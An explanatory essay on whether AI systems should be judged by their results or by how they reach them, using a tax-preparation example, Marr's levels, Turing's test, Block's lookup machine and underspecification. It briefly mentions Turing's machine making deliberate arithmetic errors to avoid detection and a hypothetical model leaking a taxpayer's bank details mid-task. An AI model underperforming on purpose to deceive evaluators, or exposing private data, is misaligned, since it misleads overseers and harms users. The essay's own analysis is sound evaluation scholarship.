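# Judging AI by Its Results or by How It Reaches Them

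## What is the difference between judging results and judging how they were reached?

Evaluating an AI system means finding out what it can do and how much people can rely on it. Most evaluators set tasks and score the answers. Some also look at how the system reached its answers, and a few also compare that process with a person's. Researchers disagree about how much the process should count, partly because they use evaluations to answer different questions.

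Suppose an accountant, an ordinary tax program and a language model (a system that has learned from huge amounts of text to produce text of its own) each prepare the same person's tax return from the same wage slips, bank statements and receipts. Assume that all three returns are correct on every line, although Gizmodo has reported that chatbots made large errors on practice returns. An examiner then receives only the three returns.

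She can redo the arithmetic, check that the entries agree with each other and look up the rates. She will find no errors, and no sign of which return is the accountant's and which is the model's. But she can't tell whether the accountant read the receipts or just updated last year's return, or whether two slips in the model's working happened to cancel out. She also can't tell whether the tax program has a rule for farm income, because this taxpayer has none, or whether any of the three sent the taxpayer's bank details somewhere they shouldn't have. Gizmodo raised a similar problem about the chatbot Grok, which had on paper saved someone $1,400. Nobody could tell from that figure whether Grok had found overlooked exemptions or made things up.

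### What counts as process

The examiner is doing output-based evaluation, which means scoring a system only on whether its final result is correct or good enough. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes doing this on a much larger scale. It would track progress toward artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the breadth of human ability, by testing systems on ten faculties, from perception to social cognition. The tests would focus on what a system accomplishes, "not on how it does so", which keeps the proposal neutral about how to build such AI.

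Process-based evaluation examines how a system reached its result as well as the result itself, by looking at the steps it took, the reasons it stated or its internal computation. Human-manner evaluation is the kind of process-based evaluation that tests whether the system works as a person would. An auditor who reads an accountant's worksheets is doing process-based evaluation but not human-manner evaluation, because she cares whether the steps are right, not whether they are typically human. Testing for human manner takes more work. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) recommends a detailed comparison with human judgments and a precise hypothesis about which aspects of human behaviour a model should capture.

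"Process" can mean the visible steps, the stated reasons or the internal mechanism, and evidence about one is often useless for judging another. Visible steps include opening a bank statement, using a calculator or sending an email. A complete log made during the work is good evidence of them.

Stated reasons are easier to collect than to trust. The preparer may write that the taxpayer qualifies for a home-office deduction because she uses the room only for work. That explanation is faithful if it matches what produced the answer. Checking this takes an experiment, such as changing the fact about the room and running the return again to see whether the deduction disappears. People have the same trouble with their own reasons. The linguist Noam Chomsky, in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), held that speakers follow grammatical rules that lie mostly beyond their awareness, so what they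 report about their own knowledge may be wrong. He still thought that a person's statements about what he sees can be compelling evidence for a theory of vision, though the theory has to explain how he sees rather than what he says about it.

The mechanism is the internal computation that turns a system's input into its output. An engineer can read the rules in a tax program's code, but a language model has only a vast set of learned numbers, called weights, so researchers have to experiment on it. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, explain such experiments with a story from child psychology. Someone moves Maxi's chocolate from the blue cupboard to the green one while he is away, and the model is asked where he will look for it. The model may give the right answer, the blue cupboard, because it keeps track of Maxi's belief, or because the story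 and its answer were in the training data.

To find out, researchers first train a small classifier to predict, from the model's internal activity, where Maxi thinks the chocolate is. Success is some evidence, but the classifier may have learned the task itself, or the model may hold the information without using it. So they alter the encoded belief and check whether the model's answer changes with it. In the tax case, they would find whatever encodes that the taxpayer is married, switch it, and see whether the tax changes as the law requires. Van Duijn and colleagues rate this kind of causal evidence the strongest and the scarcest. It requires access to the weights, which has mostly confined the work to small models and narrow tasks.

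### Marr's three levels

Much of the vocabulary for separating what a system does from how it does it comes from David Marr, who studied vision. An early working paper, Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, has four "nearly independent" levels of description. The version that became standard has three, which the University of Basel's *Blueprints of the Mind* summarises. The computational level covers the goal of a computation and why that goal is appropriate. The algorithmic level covers how the system represents its input and output, and the procedure that turns input into output. The implementation level covers how the system is physically realised.

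A cash register is the usual small example, and the University of Edinburgh's *Marr's Levels of Analysis* goes through it briefly. What the register computes is addition. Its procedure is to add the least significant digits first and carry when the sum exceeds nine. Its medium is wires and transistors. The tax return works the same way:

| Level | Accountant | Tax program | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
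| What to compute | The tax due under the law, given the year's facts | The same | The same |
| By what procedure | Sorts receipts, questions the client, fills in worksheets | Runs formulas that programmers wrote from the tax rules | Produces text piece by piece, perhaps with a calculator; the internal procedure is largely unknown |
| In what medium | A brain, paper, a keyboard | Computer chips | Computer chips |

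The program and the model may have almost nothing in common in the middle row, even if they run on the same kind of hardware. Most of the argument about process is about that row.

Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) argue that Marr wanted the computational level, the top row, to explain both which function a system computes and why it needs to compute it, and that explaining why requires looking at the system's environment. For taxes, the "why" includes the purpose of a rule. Suppose the law lets a business deduct its expenses because the tax is meant to fall on profit, not turnover. A preparer who knows this can use that purpose to help decide how to treat an expense that no checklist mentions.

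A correct return is also only partial evidence about the top row. The tax law assigns an amount to every possible taxpayer, and the examiner has checked the amount for only one. Two preparers can agree on this return and still be computing different things, for instance because one of them relies on a shortcut, a rule that gives right answers on the cases tested but differs from the intended rule elsewhere. Output-based evaluation therefore provides evidence about what a system computes, but only from a sample of cases.

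### Performance and competence

Psychologists faced this problem long before AI researchers did. They distinguish performance, which is how a system does on a particular test under particular conditions, from competence, which is the underlying capacity the test is meant to reveal. The distinction comes from Chomsky, who separated a speaker's knowledge of a language from the actual use of it, which is full of false starts and changes of plan. He said that use would directly reflect knowledge only in an ideal speaker with no memory limits or distractions.

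Judging results and judging how they were reached can lead to different conclusions, because results can overstate or understate competence. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, give the examples of a student who passes a test by cheating and a student who knows the material but fails out of anxiety. To avoid implying that a machine "knows" things as people do, they also define competence more neutrally, as a system's computational capacity to meet the standard for a task under ideal conditions.

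Some researchers argue that people who study AI tend to neglect cases where a model fails a test despite having the ability being tested. One of their examples concerns sentences with clauses nested inside clauses. Lakretz and colleagues had found that people beat language models at matching subjects to verbs in such sentences. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. When Lampinen put a few worked examples in the models' prompts, they did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced. A model can also fail a problem when it must answer at once but solve it when it may write out intermediate steps. A model that gives the wrong tax bill when it answers immediately may therefore still be able to prepare the return.

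If every failure can be put down to test conditions, no failure can count as evidence that a competence is missing. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, the psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020) suggests removing the suspected obstacle and testing again. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they may just have poor control of their hands. When researchers used a test that needs no hand control, infants stared longer at objects that seemed to float than at objects resting on a surface, which showed that the competence was there. A chimpanzee cannot speak English, perhaps because it has the wrong vocal tract, so another team raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with sign language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the syntax. When the failure remains after the obstacle is removed, it is much safer to conclude that the competence is missing.

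None of this helps a taxpayer who has already filed a wrong return, because only the system's performance matters for that return. Its competence matters to someone who wants to know what it could do under better conditions, or on next year's return.

### Human-like, human-level and sound

*From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (Subasioglu and Subasioglu, 2025) distinguishes human-like systems, which think the way people do, from human-level systems, which think as well as people do. People often use the two terms interchangeably, but the paper describes the properties as "logically independent". The tax program may beat most people at the arithmetic while working differently from all of them. A trainee who reasons just as a senior accountant does, but keeps misreading receipts, is human-like and well below the level of the job.

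What "human level" means depends on which humans are tested and under what conditions. Burnell and colleagues propose giving a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education the same tasks, instructions and tools as the AI system, then calculating what percentage of them the system outperforms. This baseline is reasonable for general abilities but probably lenient for preparing tax returns, which people pay accountants to do. A measured human level also has the same limits as any other performance figure. *H-ARC* (2024), which measured how people do on a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, warns that the average might have been different with bonuses for correct answers, more time pressure or a broader group of participants.

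The opposite mistake is to score nonhuman performance against an inflated idea of human competence, which *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls "anthropofabulation." An example would be holding one misplaced digit against the model without ever having counted the accountant's errors.

Being human-like is also different from being sound, which means using a method that works beyond the cases tested. Millière and Rathkopf give the example of addition. A system that has memorised a giant table of sums is not competent at addition, because it can't answer sums that aren't in the table, but a system that has learned a general procedure is competent even if no person adds that way. They call it "mechanistic chauvinism" to assume that a method must lack generality because it differs from the human one. Human methods can also be unsound, as when people do their taxes by copying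 last year's return and changing the figures, which goes wrong when the law changes.

Subasioglu and Subasioglu want more attention to human-like organisation, partly because a high score may reflect only that the test material was in the training data. This is a serious objection to relying on scores, but it concerns whether a system's method is sound, so it would not apply to a system that works out tax by a general but quite unhuman method.

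### Four questions that get mixed up

Disputes over whether to judge an AI system by its results or by how it reached them often confuse four questions: whether the system is intelligent, whether it will be reliable elsewhere, whether it did harm along the way, and whether anyone can justify its work to others. How the system worked may matter a great deal for one question and hardly at all for another, and the kind of process that matters may also differ between questions.

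People disagree about whether intelligence depends on how a system reaches its results. Burnell and colleagues leave mechanisms out of their measure, while Subasioglu and Subasioglu base their definition on internal organisation. Firestone sets the issue aside, since one can ask whether a machine is intelligent without asking whether it resembles us.

Reliability is different, because she may want to use the same preparer next year, and the mechanism is evidence about cases nobody has tested. Resemblance to people matters less directly. A person's skill at one task is often a guide to their skill at similar ones, but the Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* argues that this does not hold for current AI. A human-like mechanism might restore some of that predictability, but so might a sound mechanism of another kind. Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026) make a similar shift in *Just aware enough*,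 from asking whether a system's capacities resemble those of humans to asking what it needs to do a given task.

Judging whether a model caused harm on the way to a result mostly means looking at its visible steps. If a model preparing a tax return posts the taxpayer's bank details on a public website while looking up a rule, it has caused harm even if the return is perfect. This is true whether or not a person would have done the same. A test of ability might miss this kind of harm, which is why Burnell and colleagues treat a system's tendencies, including its willingness to take risks, as something to evaluate separately from its abilities.

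Justification depends on reasons that another person can check. If the tax authority questions a home-office deduction, the taxpayer needs the rule, the receipts and an argument that connects them. The deduction is just as lawful if an accountant spotted it on a hunch and found the rule afterwards. The same argument would work if the idea had come from a language model that nobody understands, but the tax authority could learn very little from it about how the model will treat the next taxpayer.

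## Why do some hold that only the results count?

Some defenders of output-based evaluation think that good enough results settle whether a machine is intelligent. Others claim only that results are easier to measure than processes and matter more to the people they affect. The best-known argument, made by the mathematician Alan Turing, is about intelligence.

### Turing's imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game. He wrote that answering the original question by looking at how people ordinarily use the word "think" would amount to holding an opinion poll. In the game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. A machine then takes the man's part, and the new question is whether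 the interrogator is wrong as often as before.

Players in Turing's imitation game exchange typed messages, which hide their voices and looks, so they compete only on what they can put into words. Turing did not want to penalise a machine for losing a beauty contest, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. He was also willing to admit machines whose builders could not explain how they worked because they had built them largely by experiment. This fairly describes today's language models, and it doesn't count against them under his rules.

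The game scores outputs by how closely they resemble a person's, not by whether they are correct. In one sample exchange, the player takes about 30 seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764 and answers 105,621, which is 100 too low. Turing explains later in the paper that a machine would make such mistakes on purpose, because perfect arithmetic would give it away. A machine that did the same when preparing a tax return would introduce errors. He also conceded that a machine might do something that should be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. Such a machine could fail the game, so Turing treated failure as little evidence either way and cared about what would follow if a machine passed.

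Turing defended the imitation game by appealing to how people judge each other. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had argued in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing answered that, on the strictest reading of this view, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be that machine, and the same is true of another person. In practice, people adopt the "polite convention that everyone thinks", and he saw no good reason to hold machines to a stricter standard.

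Turing also answered the worry that a machine might merely parrot. Examiners already deal with parroting in students through oral examinations. In his example, the examiner asks a sonnet-writer whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day", and the writer says it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the writer objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner brings up Christmas, the writer replies that the phrase means a typical winter's day. A recording of somebody reading a sonnet could not answer such questions. An examiner who suspects that a tax preparer has copied last year's return can likewise ask what would change if the client had married in June. Evaluating outputs can therefore be much more searching than marking one finished piece of work.

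### The comparison with psychology

Konigsberg (2026), in *Beyond Behavior*, replies that judging a machine differs from judging a person. When a woman says she is in pain, her listeners also know that she has a nervous system and a body that can suffer injury, that she learned what pain means by feeling it as a child, and that she shares their evolutionary history. This knowledge helps them infer what she feels from what she says, but with a machine the same inference has to rest on behaviour alone.

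This is most convincing about feelings, which Jefferson had in mind. People can file a tax return without finding out whether its preparer can feel pain. But Konigsberg also makes an argument about abilities. A correct answer can come from memory or from surface features of the question as well as from reasoning. The philosopher Ned Block imagined an extreme case, a machine that converses by looking up every reply in a vast table. If a researcher reports that a model scored 86% on an exam and adds that it understands language, Konigsberg wants evidence of understanding beyond the score.

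Some writers hold on principle that only the results count. Miessler (2025), in *Judge AI by Outputs, not Mechanism*, proposes that a machine understands if it produces an output that would have required understanding from a human. The weak point is the step from humans to machines, because a person needs some understanding of arithmetic to multiply two large numbers, but a pocket calculator needs none. Miessler avoids this difficulty by defining understanding as the ability to interpret a task well enough to produce an acceptable result. His conclusion follows from that definition, but it then adds no information beyond the results themselves.

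Training makes the problem worse for conversation tests in particular. Developers train language models partly on people's preferences among their answers, and people prefer answers that seem thoughtful. Konigsberg points out that a judge who treats a thoughtful-seeming answer as proof of thought is checking for the same quality that training rewarded.

Konigsberg's case is mostly historical. In 1913 the psychologist John B. Watson declared that psychology should study observable behaviour, not mental states. This approach, behaviourism, dominated the field for about half a century. It produced careful, repeatable experiments but could not explain some ordinary facts. In 1958 Jean Berko showed children a drawing of an invented creature called a "wug", then a drawing of two, and the children called them "wugs". They had never heard that word, so they must have been applying a rule, and behaviourists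 did not allow explanations of that kind.

Psychologists then began to work out internal processes from their effects. Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler asked people whether two drawings showed the same object turned to different angles. Each additional 60 degrees added about a second to the time people took to answer, as if they were rotating the object in their minds at a constant speed. A record of right and wrong answers would not have shown this. Konigsberg thinks AI evaluation should change in the same way, keeping behavioural tests but no longer treating them as sufficient.

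The history of psychology supports Turing's side more than it first appears to, because response times and invented plurals are also behaviour. Psychologists made progress by choosing better behaviour to record and developing better theories to link it to internal processes, and evaluators can do much of this without examining a model's internals. Konigsberg suggests, for instance, comparing problems that have a familiar structure and new content with problems that have familiar content and a new structure. A system that reasons from learned principles should do better on the problems with new content, while one that relies on memory should do better on those with a new structure. Defenders of output-based evaluation could adopt this test, because it only requires scoring answers. They would still disagree with Konigsberg about the purpose of the scores, since Konigsberg uses the pattern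 of failures to learn about the mechanism.

Konigsberg admits that the comparison has limits. Psychologists knew that people had internal processes and argued over how to study them, but it is an open question whether anything that happens inside an AI deserves to be called reasoning. Researchers can, however, inspect a model's weights and activity directly, which Watson's successors could never do with a brain.

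### Neutrality about method

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind focus on results for a more practical reason. In *Position*, they compared nine definitions of artificial general intelligence and drew up six principles for a better one. The first is "Focus on Capabilities, not Processes". They argue that what a machine can do is easier to measure than whether it thinks, and more important for judging its effects on the world. They object to definitions that require consciousness because scientists have no agreed way to detect it. They also see no need for a machine to work like a brain, since current language models succeed without learning as people do.

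The "Levels of AGI" proposed by Morris and colleagues rate AI systems by what they can do. One scale runs from "Emerging", about as good as an unskilled person, to "Superhuman", better than everyone, and another separates narrow systems from general ones. Morris and colleagues keep Turing's distinction between thinking and doing but reject his imitation game as a measure, partly because in practice it has mostly shown how easy people are to fool.

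Morris and colleagues qualify this principle in a footnote. They say that advances in interpretability, the study of how a model's internal computation works, may make it possible to measure processes, and that such measures may be relevant to future definitions. So part of their objection is that nobody can yet judge processes well, and that part will weaken as the tools improve.

Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, turned the emphasis on capabilities into a plan for testing them. They divide cognition into the ten faculties below. The last two combine several of the others. The tax examples are only illustrations.

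| Faculty | What it covers | In preparing a tax return |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Taking in images, sound or text | Reading a faded receipt |
| Generation | Producing text, speech or actions | Filling in the form |
| Attention | Focusing on what the task needs | Finding the business expenses in a long bank statement |
| Learning | Gaining knowledge or skills | Picking up a rule that is new this year |
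| Memory | Keeping track of information over time | Recalling a detail the client gave an hour ago |
| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions | Working out whether a deduction applies |
| Metacognition | Monitoring one's own thinking | Noticing that a figure is a guess |
| Executive functions | Planning, holding back, switching approach | Waiting for a missing slip before adding up |
| Problem solving | Overcoming obstacles to reach a solution | Reconstructing income from incomplete records |
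| Social cognition | Interpreting people and responding suitably | Asking tactfully about a divorce |

Testing would take place in three stages. Evaluators first give the system many tasks, each aimed at a particular ability. They keep the tasks private so that the system can't have seen the answers in training, vary the format and difficulty, and have an independent party audit the tasks and results. They then collect the human baseline, and finally profile how the system compares with it on each faculty. A system that falls below the human median on even one faculty will probably struggle with some real work. One that reaches the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample, though Burnell and colleagues would still want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions.

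The categories are based on human abilities because people are the standard of comparison and psychologists have spent decades mapping those abilities. Using them does not require a machine to work the way people do. For example, Burnell and colleagues would test only how well a machine keeps track of information, not whether it has separate short-term and long-term memory mechanisms as people do. They also expect some human processes to be irrelevant to AI, and note that some systems already have senses that people lack, such as measuring distance with lasers.

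Staying neutral about method is difficult, however. Burnell and colleagues remark in passing that automatic pattern matching would not usually count as reasoning. Whether a system is reasoning then depends on how it gets its answer, which a correct answer can't show. Tools raise the same difficulty. If a system looks up a historical date on the internet, a question meant to test its memory has tested its ability to search. Evaluators have to know something about how the system got its answer to know which ability they have scored. This affects construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the general ability it is said to measure, which Burnell and colleagues list among the main sources of uncertainty in their results.

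### Submarines, aircraft and chess programs

Engineers have often matched or beaten nature with methods nature doesn't use. Aircraft fly without flapping their wings, and calculators do arithmetic without counting on fingers. Morris and colleagues rank the chess program Stockfish as superhuman within its narrow field, and nobody requires it to play like a human first. A submarine crosses the ocean whether or not people call that swimming. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1984) made the most quoted version of this argument in *The threats to computing science*, where he said that whether machines can think is "about as relevant as the question of whether Submarines Can Swim".

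These examples are strong evidence that a method can work without being humanlike, but much weaker evidence that the method doesn't need examining. Engineers know why a wing produces lift, so they can predict how an aircraft will behave in conditions no test pilot has met. A calculator's designers can explain why it will correctly add two numbers that nobody has added before. People trust these machines partly because somebody has examined how they work, and users of a language model usually can't rely on that.

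People also made narrower claims for such machines. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Konigsberg recalls that IBM's engineers described it in terms of search depth and special-purpose hardware, and did not credit it with understanding chess. They inferred from its wins that it was good at chess. Language models can attempt almost any task that someone can put into words, which tempts people to infer general intelligence from the same kind of evidence.

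### Anthropocentric bias

Requiring AI to use human methods can also be criticized as a bias. Millière and Rathkopf use the term "anthropocentric bias" for judging language models by human standards without good reason. They describe two forms of it, misreading the models' failures and misreading their successes.

"Auxiliary oversight" means misreading a model's failures by overlooking incidental obstacles, such as the lack of worked examples in the test with nested clauses. Sometimes the obstacle is an extra demand in the task. Hu and Frank tested whether models can tell "every child has studied" from "every child have studied". Asking a model which sentence was better English often gave worse results than checking which one it rated as more probable, because answering the question takes a skill beyond grammar.

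Too little computation can have the same effect. One experimental model can repeat its internal processing before it answers. It had to complete a sentence about someone who needed larger jars for glow sticks because something was too big. After a few rounds of processing it favoured "jars", but after more it correctly favoured "glow sticks". In other cases one mechanism interferes with another. Researchers found that a small network had already learned a general method for a type of addition while answers it had memorised earlier were still lowering its test scores.

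People misread an AI's successes when they assume that a method can't be general if it differs from the human one, which is known as mechanistic chauvinism. Millière and Rathkopf sum up the assumption in the slogan "all cognitive kinds are *human* cognitive kinds".

Millière and Rathkopf treat human abilities as a guide to what to look for in language models, one that researchers can revise as they learn how the models work. They consider the objection that human thought seems the natural yardstick, because humans are the only undisputed example of thinking that runs on language and language models learn from human writing. They agree that research has to start with humans. But if the definition of an ability included the biological material that carries it out in people, no computer could ever have the ability, and no experiment would be needed to show it.

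This seems right as an argument against judging AI by whether it works the way humans do, but it doesn't support judging by results alone, and Millière and Rathkopf don't use it that way. They warn that models can be right for the wrong reasons, and say the most direct way to find out whether something incidental caused a failure is to look inside the model. They are cautious about that too, because researchers can find a recognisable pattern in a network that contributes very little to what the network does. Their position still allows AI to be judged by how it reaches its results, and rejects only the demand that it reach them as a human would.

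### What the tests would have to cover

Konigsberg accepts that output-based evaluation is enough for judging whether a system works reliably under the conditions of the test. Anyone who relies on results alone therefore has to assume that the tests cover the cases that matter. Dijkstra, though impatient with questions about thinking machines, distrusted that assumption. In a 1970 remark still taught in a University of Washington software course (2014), he said that testing can show that a program has bugs but never that it has none.

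According to *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, an analysis of the remark, he allowed an exception in the same essay for programs with a limited number of possible inputs, where a tester can try them all. Tax returns have too many possible inputs for this. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a taxpayer allow more than a million combinations, before anyone enters an amount.

Examining the process can also miss problems. The Washington students also saw a warning that the computer scientist Donald Knuth attached to some of his code: "I have only proved it correct, not tried it." *Dijkstra's Aircraft* (Brucker, 2016) asks readers which aircraft they would take, to make them question the common view that mathematical proof is the ideal and testing a necessary evil. A proof covers every case its assumptions allow, but those assumptions can be wrong about the world, and a trial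 run may expose the error.

Morris and colleagues think that tests don't have to be complete, because if a system passes most of a broad set of tasks, including new ones that testers keep adding, the failures nobody has found will eventually be "so specialized or atypical as to be practically irrelevant". Sampling gives this some support. Suppose an evaluator picks 300 tax returns at random from a preparer's future clients and finds no errors. If the preparer got 1% of returns wrong, a sample with no errors would occur only about 5% of the time, so the evaluator can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 1%.

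But an error rate is an average over clients. If one client in a thousand has farm income, about three in four samples of 300 will contain no farmer, so a preparer that gets every farm return wrong will usually pass. That failure may be "practically irrelevant" to the evaluator, but not to the farmer. The calculation also assumes that future clients resemble the ones in the sample. The guarantee no longer holds under what researchers call distribution shift, when the mix of cases in use differs from the mix in the test. If the preparer moves to a farming district, its 300 correct returns will be very poor evidence of how well it will serve its new clients.

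## Can two systems give the same answers and still differ in a way that matters?

Two tax preparers who get the same 300 returns right may work differently, and that difference might lead them to different answers on the 301st. If it never affects any return, it is less obvious why anyone should care. The best-known argument that a difference can matter even when it never changes the answers uses Ned Block's lookup machine, and it concerns whether a system is intelligent, not whether it is useful.

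### A machine that looks up every reply

Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, wanted to refute the idea that intelligence is just a matter of behaving in a certain way, so he first made that idea as strong as he could. Turing's test relies on a human judge, and simple programs can fool people. Joseph Weizenbaum had written one that imitated a psychiatrist by spotting key words such as "father" and replying with stock questions, and his secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Block therefore dropped the judge and used a stricter definition, on which a system is intelligent if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to anything anyone might type. He chose the word "capacity" because a paralysed person, or someone who prefers to seem stupid, may have it without ever using it.

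The argument starts from the test's time limit. People can type only so many sentences in an hour, and English has a finite number of words, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is enormous but finite. A large team of programmers with unlimited time could in principle write out all the conversations in which the second speaker always replies sensibly. To make the replies convincing, they might answer every question as one particular person would, such as Block's Aunt Bertha.

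The machine stores this list. When the examiner types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the second sentence. When the examiner replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences so far, picks one and types the fourth. It continues like this until the hour is up. Its replies are sensible whatever the examiner says, so it meets the definition. But Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because it only searches a list.

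If Block is right, the capacity to behave sensibly is not enough for intelligence, which also depends on what produces the behaviour. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy raised the possibility of such a table in 1956, but people usually associate the argument with Block.

Block's machine is unintelligent because it does so little processing, not because its programmers did all the thinking in advance. Block encourages the second explanation with a story about a man called Jones, who plays chess against two grandmasters at once. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves in his game against the other, so he plays brilliantly without understanding anything. But Block adds in a footnote that the machine would be just as unintelligent if its list had come about by a cosmic accident, with no programmers at all. A machine with general methods for learning and solving problems could be intelligent in its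 own right, even though people had designed it.

Block's argument also rules out only one kind of process, and doesn't require machines to think as people do. He imagines Martians who trade with humans and make films that humans enjoy, but whose minds turn out to work by very different processes. He writes that calling them unintelligent for that reason would be "crude human chauvinism".

In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, Ben-Yami (2005) agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but thinks Block has the wrong explanation. He places the fault in the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes, and compares the machine to a suitor who recites romantic lines that somebody else whispers to him. This comparison may help Block more than it hurts him. The woman he is courting hears exactly what she would hear from a real poet, so she has to learn where he gets his lines to find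 out that he isn't one. That is a fact about how he produces them, though not about the inside of his head.

### Could such a machine exist?

The most obvious objection is that the list would be too long. Block estimates its length himself. English has roughly 10^30 grammatical sentences of 20 words. If only 10^15 of them make sense, and an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, there are (10^15)^100, or 10^1500, possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. If a list-searcher would meet a definition of intelligence, the definition is wrong, even if nobody could build one.

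This reply protects Block's conclusion about the concept of intelligence, but it doesn't help someone who is judging a real system. No real system stores 10^1500 conversations, so a system that replies sensibly to unpredictable questions for an hour must be doing something other than looking up whole conversations. Konigsberg restates Block's point for today's AI by claiming that no behavioural test can distinguish a system that reasons from one that has memorised a table. This is true if the table is complete, but a table small enough to build has gaps that a tester can look for.

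Limited storage also forces a system to compress, replacing a long list of answers with something shorter that can regenerate them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested building this into the definition of intelligence, making it the capacity to reply sensibly without a search that grows exponentially as the conversation gets longer. Block answered that this concedes his main point, since it is a condition on how the system works. He also doubted that people would meet the condition, because human thinking may only postpone the exponential growth long enough to be practical.

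Compressing the table doesn't guarantee intelligence, and Block suggests several ways to shrink it without making the machine any smarter. The programmers could limit the conversation to Basic English, which has 850 words. They could store shared openings only once, in a branching tree. They could also add stock replies like Weizenbaum's, since real people get bored and misread questions, and the machine would only have to do as well as most of them. So the need to compress makes pure lookup very unlikely in a real system, but the system may still rely on a collection of tricks instead.

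Another objection is that real tests can be open-ended. The programmers have to know how long the conversation will last, and an examiner who could continue indefinitely would eventually reach the end of the list. Block replies that people have limits too, since nobody could pass a test that lasted 500 years. A critic can answer that death is irrelevant because, as Chomsky held, a person's way of understanding language has no built-in limit. Block grants this, but to say it the critic has to separate a person's understanding of language from their memory and lifespan, which means talking about internal mechanisms. An open-ended test is therefore better at detecting real machines that rely on lookup, but it doesn't save the view that behaviour is all there is to intelligence.

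For a narrow task, a complete table may be easy to build. If a tax depends only on income, and incomes are whole numbers up to a million, the table needs about a million rows. Nobody would call it intelligent, but it would never produce a wrong bill within that range. Block's machine likewise never gives a bad reply during its test. People who only want their taxes done correctly have more reason to worry about a system that has compressed the table badly than about the table itself.

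### Three ways to calculate a tax

Suppose a country taxes the first 10,000 of income at 10% and everything above that at 20%. System A applies the brackets as the law states them. For an income of 30,000, it takes 10% of the first 10,000, which is 1,000, and 20% of the remaining 20,000, which is 4,000, for a total tax of 5,000.

System B takes 20% of the whole income and subtracts 1,000. This taxes the first 10,000 at twice the proper rate, which adds 1,000 to the bill, and the subtraction cancels it. The bill is therefore exactly right for every income of 10,000 or more. Below 10,000, the doubled rate adds only a tenth of the income, but B still subtracts the full 1,000, so the bill is too low by the difference. At an income of 4,000, B pays the taxpayer 200 instead of charging 400, an error of 600.

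System C calculates both 10% of the income and B's figure, then takes the larger. No clerk would work this way, but the result is always right. The two figures are equal at an income of 10,000. Below that, 10% of the income is larger and is the correct tax, and above it, B's figure is larger and is the correct tax.

| Income | A: apply the brackets | B: 0.2 × income − 1,000 | C: larger of 0.1 × income and 0.2 × income − 1,000 |
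|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 400 | −200 | 400 |
| 8,000 | 800 | 600 | 800 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

Anyone who saw B's bill for an income of 4,000 would notice that it was wrong. Its bill for 8,000 is also wrong but looks ordinary.

In Marr's terms, A and C compute the same thing by different procedures, while B computes something else that gives the same answers from 10,000 up. C's procedure is sound, although it isn't how a person would work. B's is unsound but probably more human than C's, because a clerk whose clients all earn well might easily adopt it to save time. An inspector who approved only software that worked the way clerks do could therefore reject C and accept B.

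It still helps to know how C works. A few lines of algebra prove that it is right for every income under the current law, which no sample of returns could do. The same algebra shows that taking the larger figure works only because the tax rate rises with income. If a new law charged 20% on the first 10,000 and 10% above that, and somebody updated C's two formulas but left it taking the larger result, C would charge 1,400 instead of 800 on an income of 4,000. People could not have predicted this error from C's perfect record under the old law.

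### What 300 correct returns can establish

B relies on a shortcut, and the harm it does depends on who files the returns. As in the earlier example of the farmers, a tester who finds no errors in 300 random returns can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%, but only for populations like the one sampled.

Suppose that filers who earn less than 10,000 are as rare as the farmers were, at 1 in 1,000. A sample of 300 will miss them about 74% of the time (0.999^300 ≈ 0.74), and B will then get a perfect score. The tester's conclusion will be true, because B is wrong for only 0.1% of filers. Then the tax office starts using B in a district where one filer in five earns less than 10,000. B now gets 20% of returns wrong, 200 times its old error rate, although its code hasn't changed.

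The shortcut is a fault in the system, and the distribution shift is a change in the cases it receives. It took both to cause this much damage. A and C would have been fine in the new district, and B would have kept doing very little harm in the old one, except to the rare low earner.

To find the fault by testing more returns from the old district, the tester would need about 3,000 of them for a 95% chance of including even one low earner. Twenty returns from the new district would expose B about 99% of the time. One made-up return with an income of 4,000 would expose it for certain, but somebody has to think of trying it. That is easy when the tax has a single, well-known threshold, but much harder with a language model, because the testers may not know where its thresholds are.

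### Models with the same test score

A programmer could write B by mistake, but a system that learns from examples could arrive at the same rule even if its code has no mistakes. A, B, C and countless other rules all fit the training data perfectly if every return in it has an income above 10,000, and nothing in the data favours the right one.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). A training process is underspecified if it could produce many different models that do about equally well on fresh data of the same kind. Which model comes out depends on arbitrary choices such as the random seed, a number that fixes the random steps in training, including how the initial weights are set.

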